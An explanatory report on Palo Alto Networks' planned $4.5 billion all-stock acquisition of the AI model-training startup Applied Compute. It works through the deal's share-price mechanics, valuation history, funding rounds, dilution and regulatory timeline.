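# The price and terms of Palo Alto Networks' $4.5 billion purchase of Applied Compute

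## What did Palo Alto Networks agree to buy?

On 18 November 2026, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Applied Compute, a startup that helps other companies train and run their own AI models, for $4.5 billion. Riley (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* that the deal is all stock, so the sellers get shares in Palo Alto Networks instead of cash. The $4.5 billion is the headline price, the figure Palo Alto Networks announced, before any adjustments under the contract.

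The sale has not closed. Palo Alto Networks (2026) describes the contract as a "definitive agreement", which normally means a signed and binding one, but regulators still have to clear it. The company expects to complete the purchase in the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 April 2027, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*. Since the first quarter ended on 31 October 2026, the third should begin on 1 February, so the purchase should close between eleven weeks and five and a half months after signing. The news coverage does not give the number of shares that the sellers will get or the method for setting it.

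### The buyer and its reasons

Palo Alto Networks, of Santa Clara, California, sells security products for networks, cloud systems and user identities, and more recently for AI. It has more than 70,000 customers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Palo Alto Networks Acquires Console To Expand Agentic Security Capabilities*. Its revenue for the quarter to 31 October was $3.44 billion, 39 percent more than a year earlier. The headline price for Applied Compute is 18 percent of the $25 billion it paid earlier in 2026 for CyberArk, an identity security company. In January it also completed its purchase of Chronosphere, whose software monitors the data that businesses' computer systems produce (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

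Alspach reports that Nikesh Arora, Palo Alto Networks' chairman and chief executive, explained to analysts on the day of the deal why the security company wanted an AI training business. Arora said the company had set out to train its own models, evaluated nine providers that could help, and decided to buy the one it ranked first.

Arora's larger argument is about AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. A security company that inspects someone else's agent from outside cannot reliably tell when it misbehaves, he argues, because the company does not know how the agent is supposed to behave. The team that trained the agent does know, and could train a second model alongside it to watch it. On this view, Palo Alto Networks has to train models to sell good supervision of agents. Arora called this a bet, which seems right. The ranking of the nine providers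 also comes from Palo Alto Networks itself.

There is also a plainer commercial motive, as Arora wants the company to earn money from the use of AI models as well as from protecting them. He told analysts that open-weight models now carry more than 60 percent of token traffic, up from under 5 percent a year ago. Tokens are the chunks of text by which providers measure and bill the use of a model. *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026) reports the figure, though it is unclear whose traffic it covers.

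### What Applied Compute sells

Three former OpenAI researchers, Yash Patil, Rhythm Garg and Linden Li, founded Applied Compute in 2025. Patil is chief executive, Garg chief technology officer and Li chief architect, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI training and inference infrastructure*. Patil dropped out of Stanford and then spent two years at OpenAI working on the coding tool Codex and post-training systems, according to The Generalist's *No one is data ready. Absolutely no one is data ready*.

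Their business depends on open-weight models, which are AI models whose weights anyone can download and change. Weights are the numbers that set a model's behavior. Customers of a closed model can send it requests and get answers, but they never receive its weights. Most companies lack the skills and computing equipment to modify an open-weight model well.

The food delivery company DoorDash is the best-documented case. When a restaurant joins, DoorDash has to turn its menu, which may arrive as a photo, a PDF or plain text, into an orderly online listing. It already had an AI system for this, and the system coped with most menus but stumbled on the messy ones. Applied Compute's *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026) describes what the two companies did next:

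1. They built an automated grader. DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to write up a difficult menu, but they agreed much more readily when they checked a finished listing against a correct one. The companies used DoorDash's quality-control records to build software that checks listings the same way. It had to match the experts' verdicts and also give consistent scores, because erratic scores would make the training erratic.
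2. They trained a model against the grader. The model produced corrected menus, the grader turned the errors in each into a single score, and the training process adjusted the model to make high-scoring corrections more likely. This method is reinforcement learning. In one example the model learned to put a taco dinner, with rice, beans and salad, in a different category from plain tacos.
3. They tested the result. Human reviewers compared menus from the old and new systems, and the share of low-quality menus fell by roughly 30 percent relative to the old system.
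4. They put the model to work. It now handles all of DoorDash's menu traffic in the United States.

The second step is post-training, which means training an existing model further, usually on narrower material and for a particular job. The fourth is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Post-training happens in rounds, while inference continues as long as anyone uses the model.

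The 30 percent reduction is relative, so if 10 menus in 100 were poor before, about 7 would be poor afterwards. Applied Compute does not give the starting rate. It is also describing work it sells, although DoorDash staff took part and put their names to the case study. The case study does not name the model the companies started from.

Since August 2026 Applied Compute has offered the tools behind such projects as a product, the Applied Compute Agent Cloud, or AC2. Customers use it to train open-weight models, run them, and feed what happens in daily use into the next round of training. Applied Compute (2026) launched it as a private beta, a trial version for selected users, and says its researchers had already been using it to build models for Microsoft, Nvidia, DoorDash, the legal AI company Harvey and others. Nvidia also invested in the startup in November.

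Applied Compute's *Build your model factory* describes two ways to buy the service. In the managed version, the customer's engineers run the training on AC2. In the embedded version, Applied Compute's researchers join the customer's team and hand over a finished model. The company advertises training that updates all of a model's weights. LoRA, a common and faster alternative, trains only a small number of added parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

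Applied Compute also sells routers, which send each request to whichever model suits it best. In a testimonial on Applied Compute's *The Best AI is Built, Not Bought*, the head of AI at the software company Clay says a router cut the cost of running Clay's AI research tool by up to 47 percent, with no loss of quality. That figure is a maximum, so the typical saving may be lower.

Under both versions, the customer keeps the weights. Palo Alto Networks is therefore buying a platform, a research team and a set of customer relationships, but not the models Applied Compute built for DoorDash or Harvey. That makes it important that the researchers stay. Patil is to become co-chief AI officer of Palo Alto Networks once the deal closes, and Riley reports that the research team will join as well. The team will also work on Palo Alto Networks' own security products. According to Dina, Applied Compute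 will keep serving its existing customers while Palo Alto Networks offers the platform to its own. None of this coverage mentions how long Patil or the researchers have agreed to stay.

### Terms for valuations and revenue

Most of the figures in the coverage of Applied Compute are valuations or measures of revenue, and both kinds are easy to misread.

When a startup sells new shares, it and the investors first agree on what the company is worth without the new money, which is called the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. If the pre-money valuation is $90 million and the investors put in $10 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and the investors own a tenth of the company.

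Coinlive reports that Applied Compute raised $80 million in spring 2026 and was valued at $1.3 billion after the investment. The pre-money valuation was therefore $1.22 billion, and the new investors together bought about 6 percent of the company. Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round* says the company reached $3.25 billion "after securing" $350 million in the November round, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the valuation is post-money.

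Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. One common right is a liquidation preference, which entitles the holder to a set amount in a sale before ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for preferred stock equal to a tenth of a company, with the right to get that $10 million back first. If the company sells for $50 million, a tenth would be only $5 million, so the investor uses the preference and takes $10 million. If it sells for $200 million, the investor does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking $20 million. Coverage of the deal does not describe the rights that Applied Compute's investors hold.

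An annualized revenue run rate takes the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, and scales it up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than its revenue over the past year. For example, a startup that takes in $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December has revenue of $78 million for the year, but its run rate in December is $144 million.

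Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is narrower because it counts only the yearly value of continuing customer contracts. If ten customers have each signed up to pay $600,000 a year, ARR is $6 million. If the company also finishes a one-off project this month and bills $2 million for it, its revenue for the month is $2.5 million ($500,000 from the contracts plus the project). That makes the run rate $30 million, while ARR is still $6 million.

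Reporters have used different terms for what seems to be the same Applied Compute revenue figure. Riley writes that "annualized recurring revenue" had passed $100 million by early November. Dina reports $100 million in "run-rate revenue", and Alspach reports $100 million in "annualized revenue", citing Palo Alto Networks' chief financial officer, Dipak Golechha. Run rate is the safer reading because it does not assume that all of the revenue comes from continuing contracts. None of the three reporters writes that Applied Compute had already earned $100 million over a year.

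### From founding to the latest status

- May 2025: Patil, Garg and Li leave OpenAI and incorporate the company in San Francisco. The month comes from an anonymous web page, *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush*, so it is weak evidence taken alone. It does fit Golechha's statement that Applied Compute reached $100 million in annualized revenue within 18 months of its founding.
- Before the public launch: Upstarts Media reports an unannounced early funding round that included the venture capital firm Sequoia. Other investors then offer to put in money at valuations of $200 million and even $500 million.
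- 30 October 2025: SiliconANGLE covers the public launch, with $80 million in funding.
- 17 February 2026: Applied Compute publishes the DoorDash case study.
- 14 May 2026: The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins explains its investment in Kleiner Perkins' *Applied Compute* (2026). It led the $80 million round at $1.3 billion. Coinlive gives $160 million as the total raised by then, which equals the two sums of $80 million, so the early round was probably part of the first.
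- 25 August 2026: AC2 opens in private beta.
- 10 September 2026: Forbes Italia reports that the startup is seeking $350 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, in Nieva (2026), in *Tre ex ricercatori di OpenAI vogliono rendere l’IA più economica*. The valuation was thus in the press almost ten weeks before the sale to Palo Alto Networks.
- 3 November 2026: News of the completed round appears, on those same terms. The investor Elad Gil led it, and Nvidia and the venture arms of Shopify and HubSpot took part.
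- 18 November 2026: Palo Alto Networks announces the purchase, minutes after the Wall Street Journal breaks the news.
- 23 November 2026: The newest entry in Palo Alto Networks' *Resource Center Press Release* list concerns a golf sponsorship. The list holds no notice that the deal has closed or changed.
- Early December 2026: No report of a regulatory decision, a revised term or a completed sale has turned up.
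- 1 February to 30 April 2027: Palo Alto Networks expects to close the deal in this quarter, if regulators clear it.

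## How does the all-stock payment work, and what could change it?

Palo Alto Networks will pay the sellers $4.5 billion in its own stock, and the number of shares they get depends on the price used for each share. News reports of the deal leave out this step, but the company gave a price in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. It filed the form on the day it announced the deal. *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing from secwatch.observer, gives the price as $337.16 a share.

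That reference price is a 15-day volume-weighted average, which is the total traders paid for Palo Alto Networks shares over 15 days divided by the number of shares they bought. If they bought 1 million shares at $330 and 3 million at $340, the average would be $337.50. Averaging keeps a single unusual day from determining the price. For example, Riley reports that the shares gained nearly 10 percent in regular trading on the day of the announcement.

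Dividing $4.5 billion by $337.16 gives about 13.35 million shares. The summary has no share count, so this figure is a calculation. Several other terms are still unknown:

| Term | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Form of payment | Disclosed | Palo Alto Networks shares |
| Reference share price | Disclosed | $337.16 |
| Number of shares | Calculated | About 13.35 million, before any adjustments |
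| Fixed number or fixed value | Unknown | A fixed number seems more likely |
| Exchange ratio | Unknown | Depends on Applied Compute's share count |
| Purchase price adjustments | Unknown | Common in purchases of private companies |
| Employee awards | Unknown | May be part of the $4.5 billion |
| Resale limits | Partly disclosed | The shares are unregistered; any further limits are unknown |
| Regulatory condition | Disclosed | US antitrust clearance |
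| Termination rights and fees | Unknown | |

The exchange ratio is the number of Palo Alto Networks shares that the sellers get for each Applied Compute share. Applied Compute's share count is not public, but if it had 100 million shares, counting employees' options, the ratio would be about 0.1335. There may also be more than one ratio, since preferred stock can entitle its holders to more than common shareholders get.

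A summary this short probably leaves things out, and the 8-K itself may contain more, but the full contract may never become public. For the 8-K, secwatch.observer lists item 3.02, which covers sales of unregistered shares, but not item 1.01, where companies describe major contracts they have signed. That suggests Palo Alto Networks did not think the deal big enough to need a full description. As a precedent, the 8-K announcing its purchase of Chronosphere had two press releases attached but no merger agreement (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The quarterly report (Form 10-Q) for the period to 31 October could give more detail, because companies often use a note there to describe deals they signed after the quarter ended.

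### Fixed number or fixed value

Most contracts for all-stock deals fix either the number of shares the sellers will get or the dollar value of those shares. With a fixed number, the two sides agree on it when they sign, and it stays the same whatever the shares are worth at closing. With a fixed value, they agree on a dollar amount and use a share price from shortly before closing to calculate the number of shares.

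At an illustrative price of $400 a share, $4.5 billion buys 11.25 million Palo Alto Networks shares. If the price falls 20 percent before closing, to $320, the effect depends on what the deal fixes. If it fixes the number of shares, the sellers still get 11.25 million, now worth $3.6 billion. If it fixes their total value, the sellers still get $4.5 billion, but Palo Alto Networks has to issue about 14.06 million shares, which dilutes its existing shareholders further.

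A collar splits the risk of share price changes between the buyer and the sellers. For example, the contract might fix the value at $4.5 billion as long as the share price stays within 10 percent of $400, or between $360 and $440. The sellers would get 12.5 million shares at $360 and about 10.23 million at $440. The number of shares would stop changing outside that range. If the price fell to $320, the sellers would get 12.5 million shares worth $4 billion, which is $400 million more than with a fixed number of shares and $500 million less than with a fixed value.

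| Share price at closing | Fixed number: value of 11.25 million shares | Fixed value: shares needed for $4.5 billion | 10 percent collar: shares and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 (up 20%) | $5.4 billion | 9.38 million | 10.23 million, $4.91 billion |
| $400 (no change) | $4.5 billion | 11.25 million | 11.25 million, $4.5 billion |
| $320 (down 20%) | $3.6 billion | 14.06 million | 12.5 million, $4 billion |
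| $289 (down 28%) | $3.25 billion | 15.57 million | 12.5 million, $3.61 billion |

The last row matters most for Applied Compute's investors. With a fixed number of shares, a fall of about 28 percent in Palo Alto Networks' share price, from any starting price, would reduce the payment to $3.25 billion, the startup's valuation in its November funding round. From the actual reference price, that would be a fall to about $243.50.

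A move of that size is quite possible. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported in a March filing that it had bought back about 6.8 million of its own shares in late February at an average of $147.69, less than half the reference price nine months later. The rise since then also lets the company pay with fewer shares. At $147.69 a share, $4.5 billion would take about 30.5 million shares.

The filing summary fits a contract that fixes the number of shares better than one that fixes their value. A fixed-value contract would normally use an average price from the days just before closing, which nobody can know yet, but the $337.16 price is already set. However, a company that reports a sale of unregistered shares has to disclose the amount, and Palo Alto Networks may have used a recent price only to estimate it. The summary does not mention a collar.

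If the number of shares is fixed, the sellers also gain when the share price rises. Riley reports that the shares rose more than 8 percent further in late trading after the announcement. An 8 percent rise from the reference price would make 13.35 million shares worth $4.86 billion.

Palo Alto Networks used a fixed number for the stock part of its largest purchase. It agreed in 2025 to buy CyberArk, and Quartr's *Palo Alto Networks (PANW) M&A Announcement summary* gives the terms as $45 in cash plus 2.2005 Palo Alto Networks shares for each CyberArk share. Here the exchange ratio is public, so anyone can work out the payment at a given share price:

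payment per CyberArk share = $45 + (2.2005 × Palo Alto Networks' share price)

At an illustrative $200 a share, a CyberArk holder would get a package of cash and stock worth $485.10. At $147.69, the average price of the February buybacks, it would be worth $369.99. That 26 percent drop in the share price lowers the package's value by 24 percent, so the cash offsets only a little of the loss. Quartr's figure of about $25 billion for the whole purchase is also a value at the announcement. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported in another filing that the deal closed on 11 February 2026, by which time the package could have been worth quite a different amount.

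### Adjustments for cash, debt and costs

Besides the share price, Applied Compute's cash, debt and working capital at closing could change the payment. When a company buys a private business, the headline price is commonly set as if the business had no cash, no debt and a normal level of working capital, and the contract then adjusts the price for the actual amounts at closing. Working capital is roughly what customers owe the business, plus other short-term assets, minus the bills it has to pay soon.

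The disclosed terms don't confirm that the price of Applied Compute can be adjusted, but Palo Alto Networks previously announced its purchase of Chronosphere at $3.35 billion "subject to adjustments". Its purchase of CyberArk was different because CyberArk was a listed company. Buyers of listed companies rarely adjust the price afterwards, since the accounts are public and recovering money from thousands of former shareholders would be impractical.

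Here is how the usual adjustments might work for Applied Compute. Every figure except the headline price is invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Headline price | $4,500 million |
| Add cash in the business | + $400 million |
| Subtract debt | − $50 million |
| Subtract unpaid deal costs | − $40 million |
| Subtract working capital shortfall | − $10 million |
| Adjusted price | $4,800 million |

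The startup's cash raises the price because the buyer will own it after closing, and debt lowers the price because the buyer takes that on too. Deal costs are mainly the fees of the startup's bankers and lawyers, and the buyer becomes responsible for any that are unpaid at closing. The working capital adjustment is meant to stop a seller from building up cash by delaying its bills. If a startup delayed $10 million of payments to suppliers, it would have $10 million more cash at closing but $10 million less working capital, so the two adjustments would cancel out.

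Cash matters more than usual in this deal because Applied Compute had just raised $350 million, almost 8 percent of the headline price. Riley puts the total it had raised at more than $500 million. Assuming exactly $350 million is left at closing and there are no other adjustments, the sellers get $4.85 billion in stock if the contract pays them for cash on top of the headline price. If the $4.5 billion already includes the cash, Palo Alto Networks is paying $4.15 billion for the business, because it gets the $350 million with the company. At the reference price, $350 million is worth about 1.04 million shares.

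Both arrangements are possible, and nothing disclosed so far shows which one the two companies chose. It is also unclear how much of the money will be left at closing, because Applied Compute could spend a good part of it on the expensive computing needed to train and run AI models.

The adjustment usually happens in two steps. The seller estimates the figures a few days before closing, and the buyer pays based on that estimate. Over the next few months, the buyer checks the accounts and the two sides settle the difference. Buyers often hold back a small part of the payment until then, and in an all-stock deal that part can be shares. Someone also has to act for the former shareholders in any dispute. In the Chronosphere deal, a stockholder representative was a party to the merger agreement, according to the notice of completion from Palo Alto Networks (2026). A similar arrangement would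 be normal for Applied Compute.

### Employee awards and the recorded cost

Some of the $4.5 billion may not go to Applied Compute's shareholders at closing. Startup employees usually hold options or shares that vest, meaning they are earned over several years. A buyer often swaps the unvested part for awards of its own stock, known as replacement equity awards. Employees who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested.

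Palo Alto Networks included such awards in the price it announced for Chronosphere, $3.35 billion to be paid "in cash and replacement equity awards". If the Applied Compute price also includes awards, and they make up, say, a tenth of it, employees would receive that $450 million gradually. The other $4.05 billion would be paid at closing, in about 12 million shares.

Buyers sometimes ask founders to re-earn part of their payment by staying for several years. Nothing disclosed so far mentions such a condition in this deal.

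These awards are one reason a deal's announced price can differ from its cost in the buyer's accounts. Under US accounting rules, the buyer splits the value of a replacement award between work done before the deal closes and work done after. If an employee holds an $8 million award that vests over four years and has worked one of those years when the deal closes, the buyer counts $2 million as part of the purchase cost and records the other $6 million as pay over the next three years.

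The recorded cost of Chronosphere should therefore be lower than $3.35 billion, unless the adjustments added more than the split subtracted. Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase on 29 January 2026, two days before the end of its fiscal second quarter, so the first recorded figure should appear in the acquisitions note of that quarter's report.

With Applied Compute, the gap between the $4.5 billion headline price and the purchase cost could be much wider, because the rules value shares at their market price on the closing date. If Palo Alto Networks issues 13.35 million shares, the purchase cost would be $5.34 billion at a share price of $400 that day, or $3.6 billion at $270.

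### Dilution of existing shareholders

Palo Alto Networks had 821 million shares outstanding on 11 November 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Issuing another 13.35 million would bring the total to about 834 million, and the sellers would own 1.6 percent of the company:

13.35 ÷ (821 + 13.35) = 1.6%

Someone who owns 1 percent of Palo Alto Networks before the deal would own 0.984 percent afterwards. Their shares would not necessarily lose value, because the company gets Applied Compute in return. They would gain or lose depending on whether the startup is worth more or less than the price.

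The dilution estimate changes little under other assumptions. Palo Alto Networks based its profit forecast for the quarter to July 2026 on 830 million to 840 million shares, a broader count that allows for employee awards and similar claims. At the middle of that range, dilution is still about 1.6 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Applied Compute for Secure AI Models* (2026) describes the buyer as a $275 billion company, and $4.5 billion is also 1.6 percent of that. If the contract fixed the value and the share price fell 20 percent below the reference price, Palo Alto Networks would have to issue about 16.7 million shares, and dilution would rise to 2 percent.

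By comparison, the share count rose by 124 million, or 18 percent, from about 697 million in the year to November 2026, mostly because of the CyberArk purchase. The Applied Compute deal would add roughly a ninth as many shares, far too few to need a vote of Palo Alto Networks' shareholders. Nasdaq generally requires a vote when a company issues new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing ones for an acquisition.

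Palo Alto Networks could offset some of the dilution by buying back shares. Secwatch.observer reports that the company has extended a $1 billion buyback authorization to the end of 2027. At the reference price, $1 billion would buy just under 3 million shares, or 22 percent of the number it would issue for Applied Compute. An authorization only permits buybacks, so the company may buy fewer shares or none.

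### When the sellers can sell

Palo Alto Networks will issue the new shares unregistered, meaning without first filing the disclosure document that US law requires for a public offering. The law allows this for private sales to a limited group of investors, but the holders cannot freely resell the shares on the market right away. Under the usual SEC rule, investors with no control over the company must wait six months. CyberArk's shareholders were in a better position because their company was listed, and buyers of listed companies normally register the shares they issue.

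Palo Alto Networks could shorten the wait by registering the shares for resale soon after closing, which buyers often agree to do. It could also lengthen the wait with a lock-up, a contract term that bars holders from selling for a set time. The summary mentions neither.

If the ordinary six-month wait applies, the sellers could not sell on the market until between August and the end of October 2027, depending on the closing date, which is roughly eight to eleven months after they agreed the price. Even a fixed-value contract would protect them from changes in the share price only until closing.

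Stock often has a tax advantage for sellers. If a deal meets certain conditions, US investors who receive only shares can defer the tax on their gain until they sell those shares. The disclosed terms don't show whether this deal qualifies.

### Clearance and the wait for closing

secwatch.observer names only one closing condition, which is clearance under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US law that makes companies report large mergers before completing them. Both sides file details with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days while one of the two agencies considers whether the merger would harm competition. If the agency has no concerns, the companies can close when the waiting period ends. Otherwise, it can demand more documents, which typically adds months, and it can go to court to block the deal.

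A long investigation seems unlikely. The two companies mostly sell different things, and Applied Compute was one of nine providers that the buyer evaluated, so customers should have alternatives. The expected closing date also allows time for an ordinary review. If the companies filed within two weeks of signing, the first 30 days of review would end in early January, about a month before the earliest expected closing. The Chronosphere deal took 71 days from announcement to completion, and the same pace would put this closing at the end of January, just before the expected window.

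The deal probably has other conditions. Applied Compute's shareholders have to approve a merger, though in a venture-backed startup a few large holders can often do so in writing soon after signing. Such contracts also usually let the buyer withdraw if the target's business suffers severe and lasting damage before closing, but courts seldom find the damage severe enough.

The sellers take on several risks before the deal closes. With a fixed number of shares, the main one is a fall in Palo Alto Networks' share price. The sellers have also probably promised not to look for a better offer, and Applied Compute may need the buyer's consent for large contracts, new share sales or unusual pay rises. Antitrust law requires the two companies to operate separately until they have clearance. Customers may delay signing contracts, and competitors may make offers to researchers.

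If the deal failed, Applied Compute would remain independent and keep whatever was left of the $350 million, so it would be in a better position than a startup that had to sell because it was short of money. It might also receive a fee, since some contracts make the buyer pay one if regulators block the purchase. Most contracts also set a final date after which either side can end the deal. Neither term is known for this deal. A fall in Palo Alto Networks' share price would not normally release the sellers. Unless their contract has a collar or a specific right to withdraw, they would have to accept the agreed number of shares even if those shares were worth less than Applied Compute's November valuation.

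## How large was the jump from $3.25 billion to $4.5 billion?

The headline price is $1.25 billion higher than Applied Compute's valuation in its November funding round, a rise of 38.5 percent:

(4.5 − 3.25) ÷ 3.25 = 38.5%

The Israeli business newspaper's account, Globes' *With $4.5b acquisition, Palo Alto provides big returns for Casspi* (2026), gives 38 percent, while Dina writes "almost 40%". Both figures assume that $3.25 billion was a post-money valuation, which already counts the $350 million from the round. If it was pre-money, Applied Compute was worth $3.6 billion once the money came in, and the rise is only $900 million, or 25 percent:

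(4.5 − 3.6) ÷ 3.6 = 25%

### Was $3.25 billion pre-money or post-money?

The $3.25 billion figure is more likely post-money than pre-money, though the coverage doesn't settle it. Law360 reports that the startup reached that valuation "after securing" the money. Applied Compute's *The Advantage You Own* (2026) announced the previous round, in April, at a "$1.3 billion post-money valuation", and the startup's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), used the same term. Startups usually publicize the post-money figure, which is the larger of the two, and Applied Compute probably did so again in November.

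According to an earlier Open Source For You report, *Applied Compute In Talks For US$3 Billion Valuation*, the startup was negotiating at about $3 billion, and it was unclear whether that was pre-money or post-money. If $3.25 billion is post-money, the pre-money valuation was $2.9 billion, which a reporter could round to $3 billion, so both reports could describe the same price. This is weak evidence that $3.25 billion is post-money, because the price could also have risen during the talks.

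Whether the $3.25 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money matters most to the people who invested in November. If it was post-money, they bought 10.8 percent of the company, worth $485 million at the $4.5 billion price. If it was pre-money, they bought 9.7 percent, worth $438 million.

The rise could also be larger than 38.5 percent. If the contract requires Palo Alto Networks to pay for the startup's cash on top of the headline price, the sellers could get as much as $4.85 billion, 49 percent more than $3.25 billion.

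### The November round

The fullest account of the round is Bipsiq's *Applied Compute Raises $350 Million at $3.25 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its date is 2 November, a day before the coverage elsewhere and 16 days before Palo Alto Networks announced the purchase. Elad Gil led the round, and Bipsiq names 17 other investors:

- venture capital and investment firms: Kleiner Perkins, Lux Capital, Hanabi Capital, Blackstone, Diffusion, Definition, Timeless, Layer Global, Neo, Abstract, Nova, Quantum Light, First Harmonic and Swish;
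- technology companies or their venture arms: Nvidia, Shopify Ventures and HubSpot Ventures.

Applied Compute planned to spend the money on computing capacity, more staff and getting its models into use at more large companies.

Gil had already invested in the company by its public launch in 2025, and he invested again in April 2026. Investors generally trust a price more when an outsider sets it, because an existing investor gains on paper when the shares it already owns are valued more highly. However, Blackstone and Nvidia are not among the named investors in the earlier rounds, and they seem to have accepted the same price. Shopify is a customer as well as an investor, so it may have had reasons to invest besides the return on the shares.

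The $3.25 billion price probably dates from late summer, before the announcement. Nieva reported on 10 September that the startup was seeking the same terms, and the anonymous *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush* places the talks 15 months after the company's incorporation, which would be August. Both accounts describe only talks, and neither gives the date investors signed, but the terms did not change between September and November.

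The price rose 38.5 percent in the 16 days after Applied Compute announced the round. The rise looks less sudden when measured from Nieva's report, because it then took almost ten weeks, or about 15 percent a month. Applied Compute's valuation had already been rising faster than that, from $1.3 billion in early April to $3.25 billion in early September, or about 20 percent a month. These rates are rough, since investors presumably also agreed the April price some time before the company announced it, but they suggest that the sale continued a steep climb.

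### Every known funding round

Bipsiq and Applied Compute both report that the startup had raised $160 million by April 2026. The $350 million from November brings the total to $510 million, which matches Riley's figure of more than $500 million. The April round is easy to miss because it raised $80 million, the same amount the startup had announced as its total funding at its public launch.

The $80 million launch figure appears to combine two rounds. Globes reports a $17 million seed round, meaning a startup's first substantial investment, in June 2025 and another round in October, which was therefore probably about $63 million. If the seed money had been separate from the $80 million, the total by April would have been $177 million. Chowdhry (2025), in *Applied Compute Launches with $80 Million To Build Specific Intelligence*, lists the backers at launch as Benchmark, Sequoia, Lux Capital,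 Hanabi, Neo, Elad Gil, Victor Lazarte and Omri Casspi, the former basketball player who founded Swish.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $17 million | Probably $100 million | Amount from Globes; valuation from The Information |
| October 2025 | About $63 million (calculated) | About $500 million | Valuation from Globes |
| April 2026 | $80 million | $1.3 billion post-money | Applied Compute, Latham & Watkins |
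| November 2026 | $350 million | $3.25 billion, probably post-money | Bipsiq, Law360 |
| Total | $510 million (calculated) | | |

The first two valuations are the least certain. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Applied Compute was in talks at a $500 million valuation, three months after a round that valued it at $100 million. The earlier round is probably the June seed round, because the company was founded in May. Upstarts Media also reported offers at valuations of up to $500 million. Only Globes reports that a round closed at about $500 million, and none of the three outlets makes clear whether that valuation includes the new money.

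If the figures are right, the valuation rose fivefold between June and October 2025, then 2.6-fold by April 2026 and 2.5-fold by the November round. The sale price is 1.4 times the November valuation, the smallest of the four increases.

### Why a funding round and a sale measure different things

In November, investors paid $350 million for roughly a tenth of Applied Compute. The $3.25 billion valuation is their price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, is paying $4.5 billion for all the shares. This creates three differences between the two figures, which don't all affect the comparison in the same direction.

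Palo Alto Networks will be able to decide what Applied Compute sells, who runs it and what its researchers work on, which the owner of a tenth of a startup usually can't. Buyers pay extra for this power, and the extra amount is called a control premium. For listed companies, premiums of roughly 20 to 40 percent over the market price are common. If a minority stake in Applied Compute was fairly priced at a valuation of $3.25 billion, a 30 percent control premium would raise the price of the whole company to about $4.2 billion even if the business hadn't changed.

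The November investors almost certainly bought preferred stock. A post-money valuation applies the price of those shares to every share in the company, including the ordinary shares held by founders and employees, which lack the same rights. Suppose a company has 100 million preferred shares that sell for $10 each and 100 million ordinary shares worth $8 each. Its post-money valuation would be $2 billion, but its shares would be worth $1.8 billion in total.

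The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) tried to measure the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. They modeled the value of each class of shares in 135 US startups with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the share terms in the startups' legal filings. On average, the reported valuations were 48 percent above the modeled values. The gap was largest where recent investors had strong protections, such as a right to be paid before all other investors.

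If Applied Compute's valuation was too high by that average, the company was worth about $2.2 billion in the November round, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay more than twice that. This is only an illustration, because an average across 135 companies is weak evidence about any one of them, and the startup's share terms are not public. The overvaluation also tends to be small when investors have only basic protections and a company is likely to sell for far more than it has raised, and both could well be true of Applied Compute.

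Startups normally get cash in a funding round, but the sellers of Applied Compute will get unregistered shares that they probably can't sell on the market for some months. People generally value such shares at less than their market price. If the sellers valued them at 15 percent less than cash, the $4.5 billion would be worth $3.83 billion to them, and the increase from $3.25 billion would be 18 percent.

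The share-class problem suggests that 38.5 percent understates the rise in the company's value, while control and payment in stock suggest that it overstates the rise. There is too little public information to estimate any of these three effects reliably. The percentage is a fair comparison of the two announced prices, but a poor measure of how much more valuable the business became in November.

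### What a liquidation preference would change

The most common liquidation preference in US venture deals lets investors either take their money back or convert to ordinary shares. Some more generous versions return a multiple of the investment. Others, known as participating preferred stock, return the investment and then give the holder a share of whatever is left.

The table shows what the November investors would get under each hypothetical version of the terms, assuming they own 10.8 percent of the company and no other investor uses a preference.

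| Right of the November investors | Sale at $2 billion | Sale at $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | $215 million | $485 million |
| $350 million back, or convert | $350 million | $485 million |
| $700 million back, or convert | $700 million | $700 million |
| $350 million back, plus a share of the rest | $528 million | $797 million |

With the usual version of the preference, the investors would do better by converting at $4.5 billion, so the preference would make no difference. It would matter only below $3.25 billion, where their share of the price falls under $350 million. The earlier investors bought at much lower prices, so they would convert too. Everyone would then get the same amount per share, so the sale price would avoid the share-class problem that distorts the November valuation.

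The other two versions would shift a lot of money. Under participating preferred stock, the November investors would get $312 million more than under the common version, and everyone else would get that much less. Terms like these are more usual when a company struggles to raise money. Applied Compute had 18 named investors in its round and a valuation 2.5 times the previous one, so it could probably have refused such terms.

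Even a basic preference could matter if Palo Alto Networks' share price fell far enough before closing. If the contract fixes the number of shares and the price drops 40 percent below the reference price, the payment would be worth $2.7 billion and the November investors' portion would be $291 million. They might prefer to claim their $350 million first, but their ability to do so depends on which share price the contract uses to calculate the preference. If it always uses the $337.16 reference price, the payment still counts as $4.5 billion and converting is still the better choice.

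### Possible reasons for the rise

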